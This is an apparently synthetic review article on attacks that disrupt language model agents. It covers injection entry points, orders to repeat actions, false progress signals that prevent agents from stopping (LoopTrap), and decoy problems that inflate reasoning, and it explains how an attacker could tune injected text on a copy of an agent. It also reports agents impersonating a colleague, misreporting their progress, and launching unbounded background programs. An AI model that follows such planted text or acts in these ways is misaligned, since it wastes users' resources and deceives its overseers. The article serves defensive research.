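# Adversarial disruption of multi-step reasoning in language model agents

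## How an agent works through a task, and where an adversary can reach it

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools may search the web, open files, run code or send email. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, any of whom can write text meant to influence it. Most security research on this problem deals with hijacking, in which an attacker makes the agent do something specific for them, such as sending out private data. In disruption, the attacker instead wants the task to fail, stall, cost far more than it should or end in a wrong result.

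### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three vacuum cleaners on the web and write a short summary. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, the harness, runs the tool calls, keeps the history and enforces limits. The work then goes roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model reads at a given step. At the start it holds the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the request.
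2. The model replies with a tool call, a web search for the three products. The harness runs the search and adds the call and the results to the context.
3. The model asks for the first product's page. The harness fetches it and adds its text, customer reviews included.
4. The same happens for the other two products. The context now holds three web pages and whatever the model wrote between calls.
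5. The model writes the summary and asks for no further tool. The harness passes the summary to the user and stops.

An agent repeatedly reasons, acts, observes the result and judges its progress, a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. After each tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt to the model again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Anthropic's documentation for the equivalent Claude software, *How the agent loop works*, describes instructions, tool definitions, tool inputs and tool outputs accumulating in the same way.

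A sentence in a review on the first product page is therefore still in the model's context when it reads the third page and when it writes the summary. When the context nears its maximum size, the harness replaces older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The new summary may also retain a planted claim but omit its source. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary that turns "not checked" into "verified".

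### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

SQL injection is a related problem in older software. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that no such fix exists for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. Developers put markers around each stretch of text to show whether it came from the system, the user or a tool, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that these markers are the only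 separation, because the model receives everything as one sequence.

Training teaches models to give less authority to text marked as tool output. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model's internal activity can reflect the style of a passage more than its marker. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise each marker from the model's internal activity. When they applied the classifier to a real conversation in which every line carried the user's marker, it still classified passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%.

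Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose with the measured confusion, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. The models in these experiments, which include OpenAI's GPT-5 family, are no longer the newest. Most of them ignored plain injected commands at least 98% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute that resistance mainly to the models recognising familiar attacks, which would explain why skilled human testers still succeed.

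### Entry points

An attacker can reach the context by six routes, which differ a good deal in what they demand.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | When the text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| User request | Access to the input field, or a user who pastes in the attacker's text | At the start |
| Retrieved content | The ability to write in a page, document or email the agent is likely to open | When the agent opens it |
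| Tool results | Control of a service whose answers a tool passes on | After a call to that tool |
| Tool descriptions | A tool that the user installs, or a break-in at its provider | Before the first call to that tool |
| Stored memory | An earlier session in which the agent saved the attacker's text, or write access to the store | In later sessions |
| Messages from other agents | Influence over something that one agent in the group reads | When that agent passes on its output |

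Retrieved content is the easiest route for an attacker. In the vacuum cleaner task, the attacker could hide instructions in a product review. Hiding instructions in material the agent reads is called indirect prompt injection, and the attacker usually cannot observe the agent. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which the attacker knows the type of task but cannot see the agent's instructions or watch the run, and has to prepare the text beforehand.

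Attacks through tool descriptions take more effort and seem to succeed more often. Many agents get their tools from tool servers, which use a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The provider writes the descriptions, and the model reads them to decide which tool to use. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models without added protection on several collections of attacks. The models withstood at least 92.78% of attacks planted in web pages and local files. They withstood an average of 62.10% of poisoned-tool attacks on one collection and 75.86% on another, and an average of 56.67% of attacks through poisoned skill files, which are downloadable instructions that extend an agent. The agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill file, so a malicious line looks like the rest of the file.

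Messages between agents get past filters that inspect only what enters from outside. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a group of six agents that analysed financial documents. They controlled some of the content but none of the agents. Attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts through user input, 31% through messages between agents, and 43% through tool outputs. The last figure is much higher than the web results of Zhao and colleagues, but Paul and Nandy used models from 2024, reworked attacks that failed, and reported the highest rate among three models. Their figure is better read as an upper limit for that generation of models than as a typical rate.

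Memory matters because poisoning it can change an agent's behaviour long after the original interaction, when the user may have no reason to connect the two. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes an example of this.

Planted text can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. *SPA* (2026) observes that an agent can follow exactly the sequence of actions its user intended and still use a value the attacker chose, such as a bank account number in a transfer. A false noise rating on a product page would affect the vacuum cleaner comparison in the same way, and a filter that looks for commands would miss it.

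### Disruption and its four outcomes

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) presented what they believed was the first attack aimed at disrupting an agent's normal functioning, modeled on denial-of-service attacks on websites. They steered agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions that were individually harmless. Such an attack contains no request that looks dangerous, and it needs little adjustment from one agent to the next because nearly any agent can repeat itself. It differs from hijacking in its aim. One variant made agents run a specific wrong function, as hijacking does, but the purpose was to make the user's task fail.

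Disruption can end in four ways, and they call for different kinds of detection.

- Early stop: the agent quits before the work is done, for instance after one vacuum cleaner, or declines to go on.
- Endless continuation: the agent keeps searching and checking and delivers nothing until something outside the model halts it.
- Inflated cost with a correct answer: the summary is right, but the agent used many times the steps or tokens it needed. A check of the answer alone will miss this.
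- Wrong result: the agent finishes on time and recommends the wrong product.

Agents fail in these ways without any attacker. Wang and colleagues describe a test in a simulated company where an agent had to ask a colleague where a file was. The agent gave its account the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. They also found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then gave the user a final answer that no agent had written, instead of reporting the early stop.

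### Compounding error and recovery

The usual argument that long tasks are fragile assumes that a task has $N$ steps, that each step succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and that mistakes are never repaired. The whole task then succeeds with probability $p^N$. If each step is 99% reliable, a 50-step task succeeds with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$.

If an attacker lowers the success rate of one of those steps to 50%, the chance of completing the task falls to $0.99^{49} \times 0.5 \approx 0.31$. That is about half of what it was, and about the same as for an undisturbed task of 118 steps. In this model, it doesn't matter which step the attacker reaches.

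Real agents depart from the model because their steps are not independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that errors are positively correlated across steps and that this makes long tasks much less reliable than the formula predicts. Correlation alone would not have that effect. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and always fail together, both succeed in 90% of runs, against 81% for independent steps. Reliability falls below the prediction when one error makes further errors more likely, and there is some evidence that this happens. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain part of that gap, but they could not explain another result Wang and colleagues cite. Sinha and colleagues put wrong earlier outputs into a model's history, which is close to what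 a disruption attack does, and found that its later accuracy fell.

The other departure is that an agent can recover from errors. An agent that reads a false price can notice that the next page contradicts it and correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$, and a contaminated run recovers with probability $r$ or fails irreversibly with probability $b$. With illustrative values of $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, about 11% of runs avoid irreversible failure over 100 steps if recovery never happens, compared with about 64% if $r = 0.25$.

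The same model gives a rough estimate of the effect of a single planted error. If the run starts contaminated instead of clean, the survival rate drops from 64% to 54% with $r = 0.25$, and from 11% to less than 1% without recovery. An attack that also keeps the agent from noticing its mistake should therefore do far more harm than the mistake alone.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how well recovery can work. It split a task into the smallest possible pieces and corrected errors along the way. Without recovery, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would have essentially no chance of completing a million steps correctly. Agents left to themselves do worse. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that in 68 of them, the record already contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7. They often replanned,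 but no response fully removed the false belief. A language model did the annotation, and a sample of failures cannot show how often agents recover and succeed. Still, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) takes a similar view that the main problem on long tasks is less the number of errors than agents' failure to notice the first one, though it treats its own recovery data as directional.

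### Three ways a loop ends

Somebody or something has to decide that the vacuum cleaner summary is finished. Xu and colleagues distinguish three arrangements.

A harness may ask the model whether the task is complete. The model makes this termination judgment from the same context that holds the web content it has read, such as product pages, so text planted in that content can directly influence the judgment. Attacks that exploit this are called termination poisoning.

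A simpler option is for the harness to stop when the model replies without a tool call, as Codex and Claude Code do. The rule is mechanical, but the model still chooses whether to call another tool. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for its Copilot command-line agent, describes one event that records that the loop has stopped and a separate, optional event that records that the model considers the task fulfilled. When Copilot runs unattended and the second event is missing, the harness inserts a message in the user's role telling the model to continue. Text urging an agent to continue is thus a normal part of some contexts, which can only make similar text planted by an adversary harder to recognise.

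The third arrangement is an outside check, such as a software test, a comparison with a known answer or a person's approval. Xu and colleagues consider it more robust, but it suits only tasks with verifiable results. They say the vast majority of production systems rely on the other two arrangements. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI lets the model decide when the task is done but allows users to attach their own evaluator, while Google's agent toolkit leaves developers to build one.

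An outside check can also be deceived if it reads text that an adversary planted. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a command that has a second, smaller model judge after each turn whether the user's condition holds. That model reads only the conversation, without running commands or opening files, so it also sees any planted text there. It can rule a goal unmet or impossible, so deceiving it could prolong the work or end it early. A script that runs the tests itself avoids this weakness, but no such script exists for deciding whether an agent has compared three vacuum cleaners fairly. The remaining safeguard in that case is a fixed limit in the harness on steps or spending, and Anthropic's toolkit sets neither by default.

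## Injected text that keeps an agent from finishing

An adversary can try to keep an agent from finishing by ordering it to repeat itself or by giving it false reasons to think that work remains. Researchers tested direct orders first, in 2024, on models that are now long out of date. Those experiments are still useful because they compare the same order placed in the user's request, an email, a file, and a message from another agent.

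### An order to repeat

Zhang and colleagues ran 144 test cases on agents built on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The cases covered 36 sets of simulated tools, including Gmail, Slack and a bank account manager. A second language model read each tool call and made up a plausible reply.

Without an attack, the agents failed 15.3% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues then added a sentence to the end of the user's request, ordering the agent to disregard its instructions and repeat its previous action many times. The failure rate rose to 59.4%. An order to do something irrelevant but harmless raised it only to 26.4%. When the agents ran on other models, the order to repeat raised the failure rate from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models resist better. The GPT-4 results fit this conclusion, but the Claude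 2 results hardly do.

Paraphrasing requests, replacing letters with lookalikes, and appending near-gibberish strings that an algorithm had tuned to derail a model all had little effect. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the failure rate stayed between 14.2% and 15.5%. The largest effect was on Claude 2, where the tuned strings raised the failure rate to 20.0%. The strings were tuned on a different model, so strings tuned on the target itself might work better. Still, the contrast with the order to repeat suggests that the order works because the model understands and follows it.

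Zhang and colleagues also built two working agents, one that handled a Gmail account and one that analysed spreadsheet files. Without an attack, neither failed any task. The table gives their failure rates under attack.

| Where the agent read the order | Email agent, order to repeat | Spreadsheet agent, order to repeat | Email agent, order to do something else | Spreadsheet agent, order to do something else |
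|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 90% | 85% | 75% | 90% |
| Incoming email or file | 20% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The order to repeat the last action was much less effective when it came from an email, and it had no effect when it came from a file. The spreadsheet agent ignored it wherever it was placed, even in a file that contained nothing else. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this agent focused on numbers and paid little attention to text. The email agent's job was to read messages and act on them, which may be why an order to send an email still worked 60% of the time, while an order to repeat the last action makes little sense in a customer's email.

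The headline figure of 59.4% therefore applies to an attacker who can write in the user's own request. For an attacker who can only plant text in outside material, the rates in this study were 20% on one agent and 0% on another.

A successful attack did not disrupt later instructions either. The researchers left one in an agent's history and then gave the agent ten ordinary instructions, all of which it carried out normally.

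In all these tests, the agent itself judged whether it had failed. People checked every case without an attack and about 10% of the attacked ones, and Zhang and colleagues report false-positive rates of 1.3% and 2.1%. These rates are reassuring for attacks that instruct the agent to repeat itself, although there may still be false negatives. Self-judgment would be a poor measure for an attack that distorts the agent's view of its own progress.

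In the last experiment, the attacker controlled one agent and used its normal output to reach a second. The order to repeat caused failures in 30% of cases when both were email agents, and in 80% when a spreadsheet agent prepared results for an email agent to send. The spreadsheet agent had been immune to text in its files, but here the attacker instructed it directly, and it included the order in its report. An email agent has less reason to ignore the contents of a report it is supposed to act on than those of a stranger's email.

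The researchers tested the model as a simple filter by showing it various injected orders and asking whether each was harmful or broke its usage policy. It flagged every order to steal data but none of the orders to repeat. When they showed it the whole request and asked about deliberate malfunctions instead, it flagged 20% of the orders to repeat.

### False signals of progress

More plausible injected text would give the agent a reason to continue that fits the task. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of termination poisoning in May 2026.

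Suppose the agent comparing three vacuum cleaners has read all three product pages and could write its summary. One page contains a planted passage claiming that the comparison so far covers only part of what a reliable one needs. The user's request doesn't define a complete comparison, so the model relies on the passage when deciding whether to write the summary or call another tool. The agent searches again, the harness adds the new results to the context, and the model has to make the same decision with the passage still there. If no amount of searching can satisfy the passage, the agent may continue until the model stops following it or the harness stops the agent. A malicious tool server can also prolong a task through its replies.

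Agents already tend to keep working after they have finished a task. This probably helps the attacker, because a few extra checks prompted by injected text won't look strange in an agent that normally rereads its work many times. *Termination Lag* (2026) tracked coding agents that were not under attack and recorded when their code first passed the benchmark's tests. In successful runs, a median of 35% to 60% of all steps came after that point. Checking accounted for 48% to 63% of these extra steps. Some of it was sensible, because the agents could not see the tests and needed their own evidence that the code worked.

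Xu and colleagues wrote ten types of text, in four groups. They borrowed several from psychology, on the theory that an agent's subjective judgment of its progress is open to the same biases as a person's. The last column of the table shows each group's average result across the eight models they tested.

| Kind of manipulation | What the text does | Steps compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Progress manipulation | Gives a false measure of how much is done, adds further milestones, or describes the work as nearly complete | 2.3 times |
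| Cognitive bias exploitation | Poses as a rule from the system, points to effort already spent, or appeals to what experts do | 2.4 times |
| Task structure manipulation | Demands checks of the checks, or makes subtasks depend on each other in a circle | 2.1 times |
| Reward shaping | Praises the agent for continuing, or gives it a low score to improve | 2.5 times |

The four kinds differ less than one might expect. The choice of model mattered far more.

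### Results with fixed texts

The tasks came from GAIA, a public benchmark of questions that an assistant answers by searching, reading files and calculating. Xu and colleagues chose 60 tasks, adapted each of the ten texts to each task, and ran every combination five times, for 3,000 attacked runs per model. They simulated the tools, as in the 2024 study, because real websites go offline or change, which could lengthen a run without any attack.

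Their measure is step amplification, the number of steps under attack divided by the number on the same task without attack:

$$A = \frac{T_{\text{attack}}}{T_{\text{normal}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the attack had no effect. Across all models and texts, the average was 2.33.

| Model | Fixed texts, average amplification | Adapted texts, average amplification | Adapted texts, tasks with steps at least doubled |
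|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50 | 3.87 | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 3.36 | 4.07 | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 3.73 | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 4.22 | 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.49 | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 4.31 | 88.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73 | 3.34 | 86.7% |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 2.61 | 71.8% |

GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was the most resistant to fixed texts. (Xu and colleagues name Gemini 3 Pro in one passage, at 1.72, but their detailed results by model and text show a much lower figure for GLM-5.) None of the eight models is among the strongest at the end of 2026, and the study doesn't show how those would do.

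Averages also obscure large differences between texts tested on the same model. Kimi K2 Thinking took 2.80 times its normal steps when the text was disguised as a system rule, but finished in 0.89 times its normal steps when the text made subtasks depend on each other in a circle. A text that fails on one model may work well on another, so an attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses has to guess which text will work.

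Amplification also depended on the task. Texts posing as system rules produced an amplification of 3.58 on technology questions but 1.68 on mathematics. Praise for continuing produced 3.71 on history and 1.68 on science. Xu and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent can check its own answer. An agent can confirm that a calculation is correct, but it can always consult another source about a historical event.

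If that is right, a vacuum cleaner comparison should be among the easier targets. This prediction goes beyond the data, though, because GAIA questions have short factual answers, so even the history questions were more definite than a request for a recommendation or a report.

### Texts adapted to the target

Xu and colleagues then built LoopTrap, a program that writes the texts itself and improves them by trial and error. It starts by finding out what kind of text the target responds to. It asks the agent four trivial questions, such as the capital of France, each once normally and once with a planted text of a different type. Each type gets a score:

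$$s = \min\left(\frac{T_{\text{injected}}/T_{\text{clean}}}{5},\ 1\right)$$

In one example, GPT-4o took 2 steps to name the largest ocean normally and 8 steps when injected text included instructions to check its own checks. The ratio of steps is 4, and the score is 0.8. An agent that ignored the text would score 0.2.

For each real task, LoopTrap picks a strategy based on past success, how little each strategy has been tried, and the scores. GPT-4o then writes three candidate texts about the subject of the task and selects the one it predicts will work best. LoopTrap runs the target agent with that text in its context and counts the steps. If the number of steps has not at least doubled, GPT-4o reads the record of the run, including the agent's reasoning, suggests why the text failed and writes a new version. Three such attempts make up an episode, and each task gets up to 20 episodes.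 LoopTrap saves successful texts in a library for later tasks.

With this procedure, the average amplification rose to 3.57 and the highest reached 25. Token use rose by a factor of 3.93. LoopTrap at least doubled the number of steps in 86.3% of agent-task pairs.

The ranking of the models changed completely. Gemini 3 Pro, previously one of the more resistant models, became the most affected, at 4.31, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was now the least affected, at 2.49. A model's resistance to a fixed set of texts evidently does not reliably predict its resistance to an attacker who keeps trying.

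Comparing 2.33 with 3.57 exaggerates the benefit of adaptation, because the lower figure includes fixed texts that were poorly suited to the model. When Xu and colleagues used only the best fixed text for each model, the average was 2.61 and the steps at least doubled in 71.7% of cases. Attacks that GPT-4o wrote without any of LoopTrap's components averaged 2.55 and at least doubled the steps in 62.3% of cases. LoopTrap's profiling step added less than five percentage points to the overall success rate, and on GLM-5 LoopTrap succeeded more often without it (77.0% against 71.8%).

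In one of three worked examples with GPT-4o, the question was which two countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have capitals furthest apart. The agent normally needed 6 steps, and a fixed text with a generic demand for more coverage added one. LoopTrap's text divided the question into phases and told the agent to verify the distance between every pair of capitals. The agent searched six websites for a table of distances, found none, calculated the distances itself, and answered after 24 steps. It gave the same answer as in the run with the fixed text.

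The length of that run depended on the simulator. If one of the invented websites had contained a table of distances, the agent might have finished much sooner. Real websites could shorten such a search, or lengthen it with broken links and login pages.

In another example, the simulated search results differed between runs. The question concerned a catastrophe described in a 2008 article. The search led to the Tunguska explosion in Siberia in the run with a fixed text and to a propane explosion in Toronto in the run with LoopTrap's text, and the agent gave different final answers. Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who does not change the agent's answer, but a longer run gives the agent more opportunities to make a mistake, and here one came from the simulated search results. Some of the extra steps may also come from differences in the tool replies, which the simulation was supposed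 to rule out.

### What the attacker would have to know

LoopTrap had much more information about its target than the attacker Xu and colleagues describe, who cannot watch the victim. It could run the target up to 60 times on the same task and read what the agent had done after each failure.

An attacker could refine an injected text before planting it by testing it on a copy of the agent. They could set up an agent with the same model and similar tools, give it the kind of task the victim is likely to receive, and revise the text until the copy takes twice as many steps as normal. Running the copy without the text would show how many steps are normal. The attacker could also read the copy's stated reasons for ignoring earlier versions, and nobody would notice the failed attempts. This seems affordable, since anyone can pay to use most of these models and many harnesses are public.

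A copy of the agent would not include the victim's private instructions, the other pages in its context, the exact wording of the request or the limits in its harness. Not knowing the wording may matter least. LoopTrap's texts worked because they mentioned the subject of the question, and someone who controls a page about vacuum cleaners can guess what an agent reading it has been asked to do.

The 86.3% figure counts the cases in which at least one of up to 60 attempts doubled the agent's steps. It doesn't measure how often a text that worked in testing works again the first time it is used against a victim, which is the important number for the victim. With up to 60 attempts, ordinary variation between runs would produce some doublings even if the text had no effect. A text selected because it once produced a long run will also tend to do worse the next time.

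The best fixed text for each model is closer to what a real attacker could do, because it was chosen without LoopTrap's feedback. Its 71.7% success rate is still somewhat inflated, because Xu and colleagues chose the texts using results on the same 60 tasks. Another of their baselines rotated through all ten fixed texts, so within ten episodes it had tried the best one for every model. It should have succeeded in about as many cases or more, but its reported rate is 56.7%. This is hard to explain unless success was counted differently for the two figures, and it makes LoopTrap's advantage over fixed texts uncertain too.

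I put most weight on the more modest result that a single well-chosen passage can often make an agent of that generation take two or three times as many steps on a short research question, at least when the tools are simulated.

### An eight-step task with and without a cap

Take a task that normally needs 8 steps. At the average amplification for adapted texts, it needs $8 \times 3.57 \approx 29$.

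The cost can grow faster than the number of steps because the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds one unit of text and the context holds nothing else, the model processes $1 + 2 + \dots + 8 = 36$ units in the normal run and 435 in the attacked one, about 12 times as many. Long fixed instructions and discounts for text the provider has already processed lower that ratio. Xu and colleagues measured a token increase only slightly above the increase in steps, so in their tests either fixed text made up most of the context or the count left out the resent history.

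Suppose the harness caps every run at 15 steps, which prevents the last 14 steps of the attacked run. In the simple model, the agent then processes 120 units of text instead of 435, so the cap avoids nearly three quarters of the processing. But the cap also stops the agent before it delivers its answer, so the user receives nothing unless the harness prompts the model for its best answer so far. Without the cap, the user would have received a correct answer, but late and at a high price.

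Xu and colleagues would count the attack on this capped run as a failure because 15 steps is below their threshold of twice 8, but Zhang and colleagues would count it as a success because the task failed.

A cap of 30 steps would not interrupt the attacked run, while a cap of 15 would stop it but also stop any legitimate task that needs more than 15 steps. The cap is harder to choose when the same agent handles both short and long tasks.

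Multiplying by 3.57 may also be the wrong way to extend these results. The three worked examples had normal runs of only 4 to 6 steps, and the attacks added 18, 6 and 5 steps. If the amount of pointless checking a planted text adds doesn't depend on the task's length, the 8-step task would take between 13 and 26 steps, and the cap of 15 would interrupt only the worst case. A 100-step task would hardly be affected. If the text instead makes the agent recheck every part of its work, the number of added steps would grow in proportion to the task's length. The difference matters a great deal for agents that work for hours, and experiments on longer tasks could show which is right.

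### Missing limits and live agents

The harm a false progress signal can do depends on whether anything other than the model can end the run. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined 17 widely used agent frameworks. Several stop when the model replies without a tool call, as Codex and Claude Code do. Others, such as Google's, provide a tool that the model calls to declare the work finished. In both designs, the model decides when to stop.

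Most large frameworks also offer a fixed limit, but developers can omit it or put it in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 of them. In 26 of the 68 loops, the model's output controlled when the loop ended. One was in a sample customer service assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty reply, the program added a message asking for a real one and called the model again, with no limit on retries.

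The 47 projects make up less than 1% of those scanned. The true share is probably higher, because the scan looked for particular code patterns and excluded loops in which an agent merely makes no progress. Hou and colleagues did not attack any of the projects, so it is unknown how many of these loops an outsider could trigger with planted text.

Evidence from agents with real tools is scarcer. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents their own email accounts, chat access and control of a computer, and let twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. One researcher, who had no authority over the agents, made four attempts to trap them in a loop:

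- Asked to watch for file changes until nothing changed, an agent waited about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.
- Asked to watch a file that its own checks would alter, the agent started two background programs with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete.
- Asked to compare notes with a second agent, it began a conversation in which the second agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin. The confusion lasted about six minutes, and the second agent ended it without help.
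- Told to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question, the two agents kept talking for at least nine days.

The nine-day conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day. It differs from termination poisoning because the researcher openly asked for an endless exchange and the agents complied. In an earlier, more damaging incident, the agents seemed to be stuck in a loop, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

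Neither a better termination judgment nor a step cap would have stopped the two background programs, because the agent had already judged itself finished after only a few steps.

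## Decoy problems that make an agent think too long

A step cap also fails against an attack that makes a single step much longer. Most current language models are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Providers charge for this text as output, though many hide it from the user. An attacker can plant an unrelated problem, a decoy, in something the agent reads. If the model works on the decoy, the agent takes longer and costs more but can still give the right answer. *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) calls this reasoning-level denial of service.

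### Why a Sudoku draws more reasoning than an olympiad problem

Kumar, Roh and colleagues released the first version of their *OVERTHINK* attack in February 2025 and have since extended it to newer models. To find good decoys, they gave several kinds of problem to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and DeepSeek-R1.

| Problem | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| Sudoku | 21,080 |
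| Markov decision process (working out the value of choices with partly random outcomes) | 14,932 |
| ARC (puzzles about visual patterns) | 11,200 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench (everyday trick questions) | 2,030 |

Olympiad problems are far harder for people than a simple Sudoku, but they drew less than half as many tokens. Kumar and colleagues suspect this is because checking a step in a Sudoku gives a clear result. The model can place a digit, test it against the row, column and box, and try something else if it doesn't fit. A model stuck on an olympiad proof often can't tell whether its last step was right, so it has little to guide a longer search.

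They didn't test this explanation directly, but other work fits it. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a model trained to backtrack did better on Sudoku than one that went straight to a solution. On CountDown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, it did worse, and the gains from longer reasoning shrank. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also found that reasoning models often continue long after reaching a correct solution, particularly in mathematics.

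### A decoy in a retrieved page

Suppose one of the product pages in the vacuum cleaner comparison contains a decoy problem. The attacker needs the model to solve it but leave it out of the summary. When Kumar and colleagues told models to solve a problem without showing the result, the models tended to ignore the problem. The attack had more success when the solution decided a trivial detail of the answer, because the model then needed the solution to write its answer.

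The researchers improved their decoys by having a language model write new versions of the ones that had drawn the most reasoning. They ran each version several times because token counts vary between runs. They also compared a general text that fits any page with one written around the facts on a particular page. On GPT-5, the general text multiplied reasoning tokens by 6.4 and the tailored text by 24.2. Refining the tailored text raised its multiplier to 27.7.

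The largest test used an unrefined general text on nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. The questions came from FreshQA, where the model reads a Wikipedia article; SQuAD, where it reads a short passage; and MuSR, which has longer reasoning tasks such as murder mysteries.

| Task | Normal reasoning tokens | With decoy | Increase | Accuracy, normal and with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
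| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times | 91%, 95% |
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times | 100%, 100% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times | 74%, 72% |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 times | 34%, 30% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 times | 56%, 64% |

With the decoy, o1 used between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens on every task. Its 46-fold increase on SQuAD was the highest in the study because o1 normally needs only 160 tokens to answer a question about a short passage. For an agent that already reasons at length, the same decoy would add a similar number of tokens, but the relative increase would be much smaller. On FreshQA, the increase ranged from 3-fold for Mistral's reasoning model to 13-fold for o1 and Gemini 2.5. DeepSeek-R1 at most doubled its reasoning on the MuSR tasks.

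The claim that answers stay correct holds well for simple factual questions. Accuracy on FreshQA fell by an average of one percentage point across the nine models. On the murder mysteries, accuracy fell for eight of the nine models, by as much as 14 points for Claude 3.7, and rose by 8 points for Gemini 2.5. The average across all nine was a fall of 5.6 points. With only 50 mysteries per model, no single drop is strong evidence, but chance alone would rarely lower accuracy in eight of nine models. A decoy may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat on questions that themselves require careful reasoning.

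### Leading the agent to a page that slows it down

Kumar and colleagues mostly measured one answer at a time. Li and colleagues wanted to slow a whole run, and they split the attack in two because agents often shorten or summarise the web pages they read. A long decoy in a product review might not survive this, whereas a short text that leads the agent to the attacker's own page probably would. The attack then proceeds as follows:

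1. The attacker places the short text, called a trigger, in material the agent reads or in instructions that other software passes to it.
2. The agent opens the attacker's page as if this were part of its task.
3. The page presents a demanding problem that seems relevant to the task, and the agent works on it.
4. The page also asks for lengthy reasoning from then on. This request is still in the context when the agent returns to its real task.
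5. The agent finishes the task correctly, but much later than normal.

An attacker with access to the model's internals writes a trigger by measuring how likely the agent is to open the page and changing the trigger bit by bit to raise that probability. Without such access, the attacker must rely on the limited probabilities that some providers reveal, or on a substitute model.

Li and colleagues created the attacker's page with a genetic search, which keeps the best candidates in each round and produces variations of them. They scored each candidate on how much reasoning it caused, whether the agent still completed its task and how consistent the effect was.

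The three agents attacked were one that shopped on a simulated website (WebShop), one that handled email and one that operated a computer. The table shows how often the trigger made the agent open the page. In each cell, the first figure is for a trigger in the agent's instructions and the second is for one in material it read.

| Model | Access to internals | Shopping | Email | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
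| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | 93%, 95% | 92%, 94% | 91%, 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 92%, 94% | 91%, 93% | 89%, 91% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | No | 54%, 58% | 49%, 52% | 41%, 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No | 51%, 55% | 46%, 49% | 39%, 42% |

Triggers worked slightly better in web pages and emails than in instructions, unlike the orders to repeat an action in the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues. However, people wrote those orders, while a search tuned these triggers to the place where the agent would read them. The success rates above 90% are also less certain than they look, because the full method succeeded between 74% and 90% of the time in tests of individual components on the same shopping agent with LLaMA.

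Once the agent had opened the page, the slowdown was large on all three models in the main test.

| Model and agent | Normal time | Time under attack | Increase in visible reasoning tokens | Agent took up the page's content | Accuracy, normal and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shopping | 18 s | 170 s | 5.1 times | 82% | 92%, 94% |
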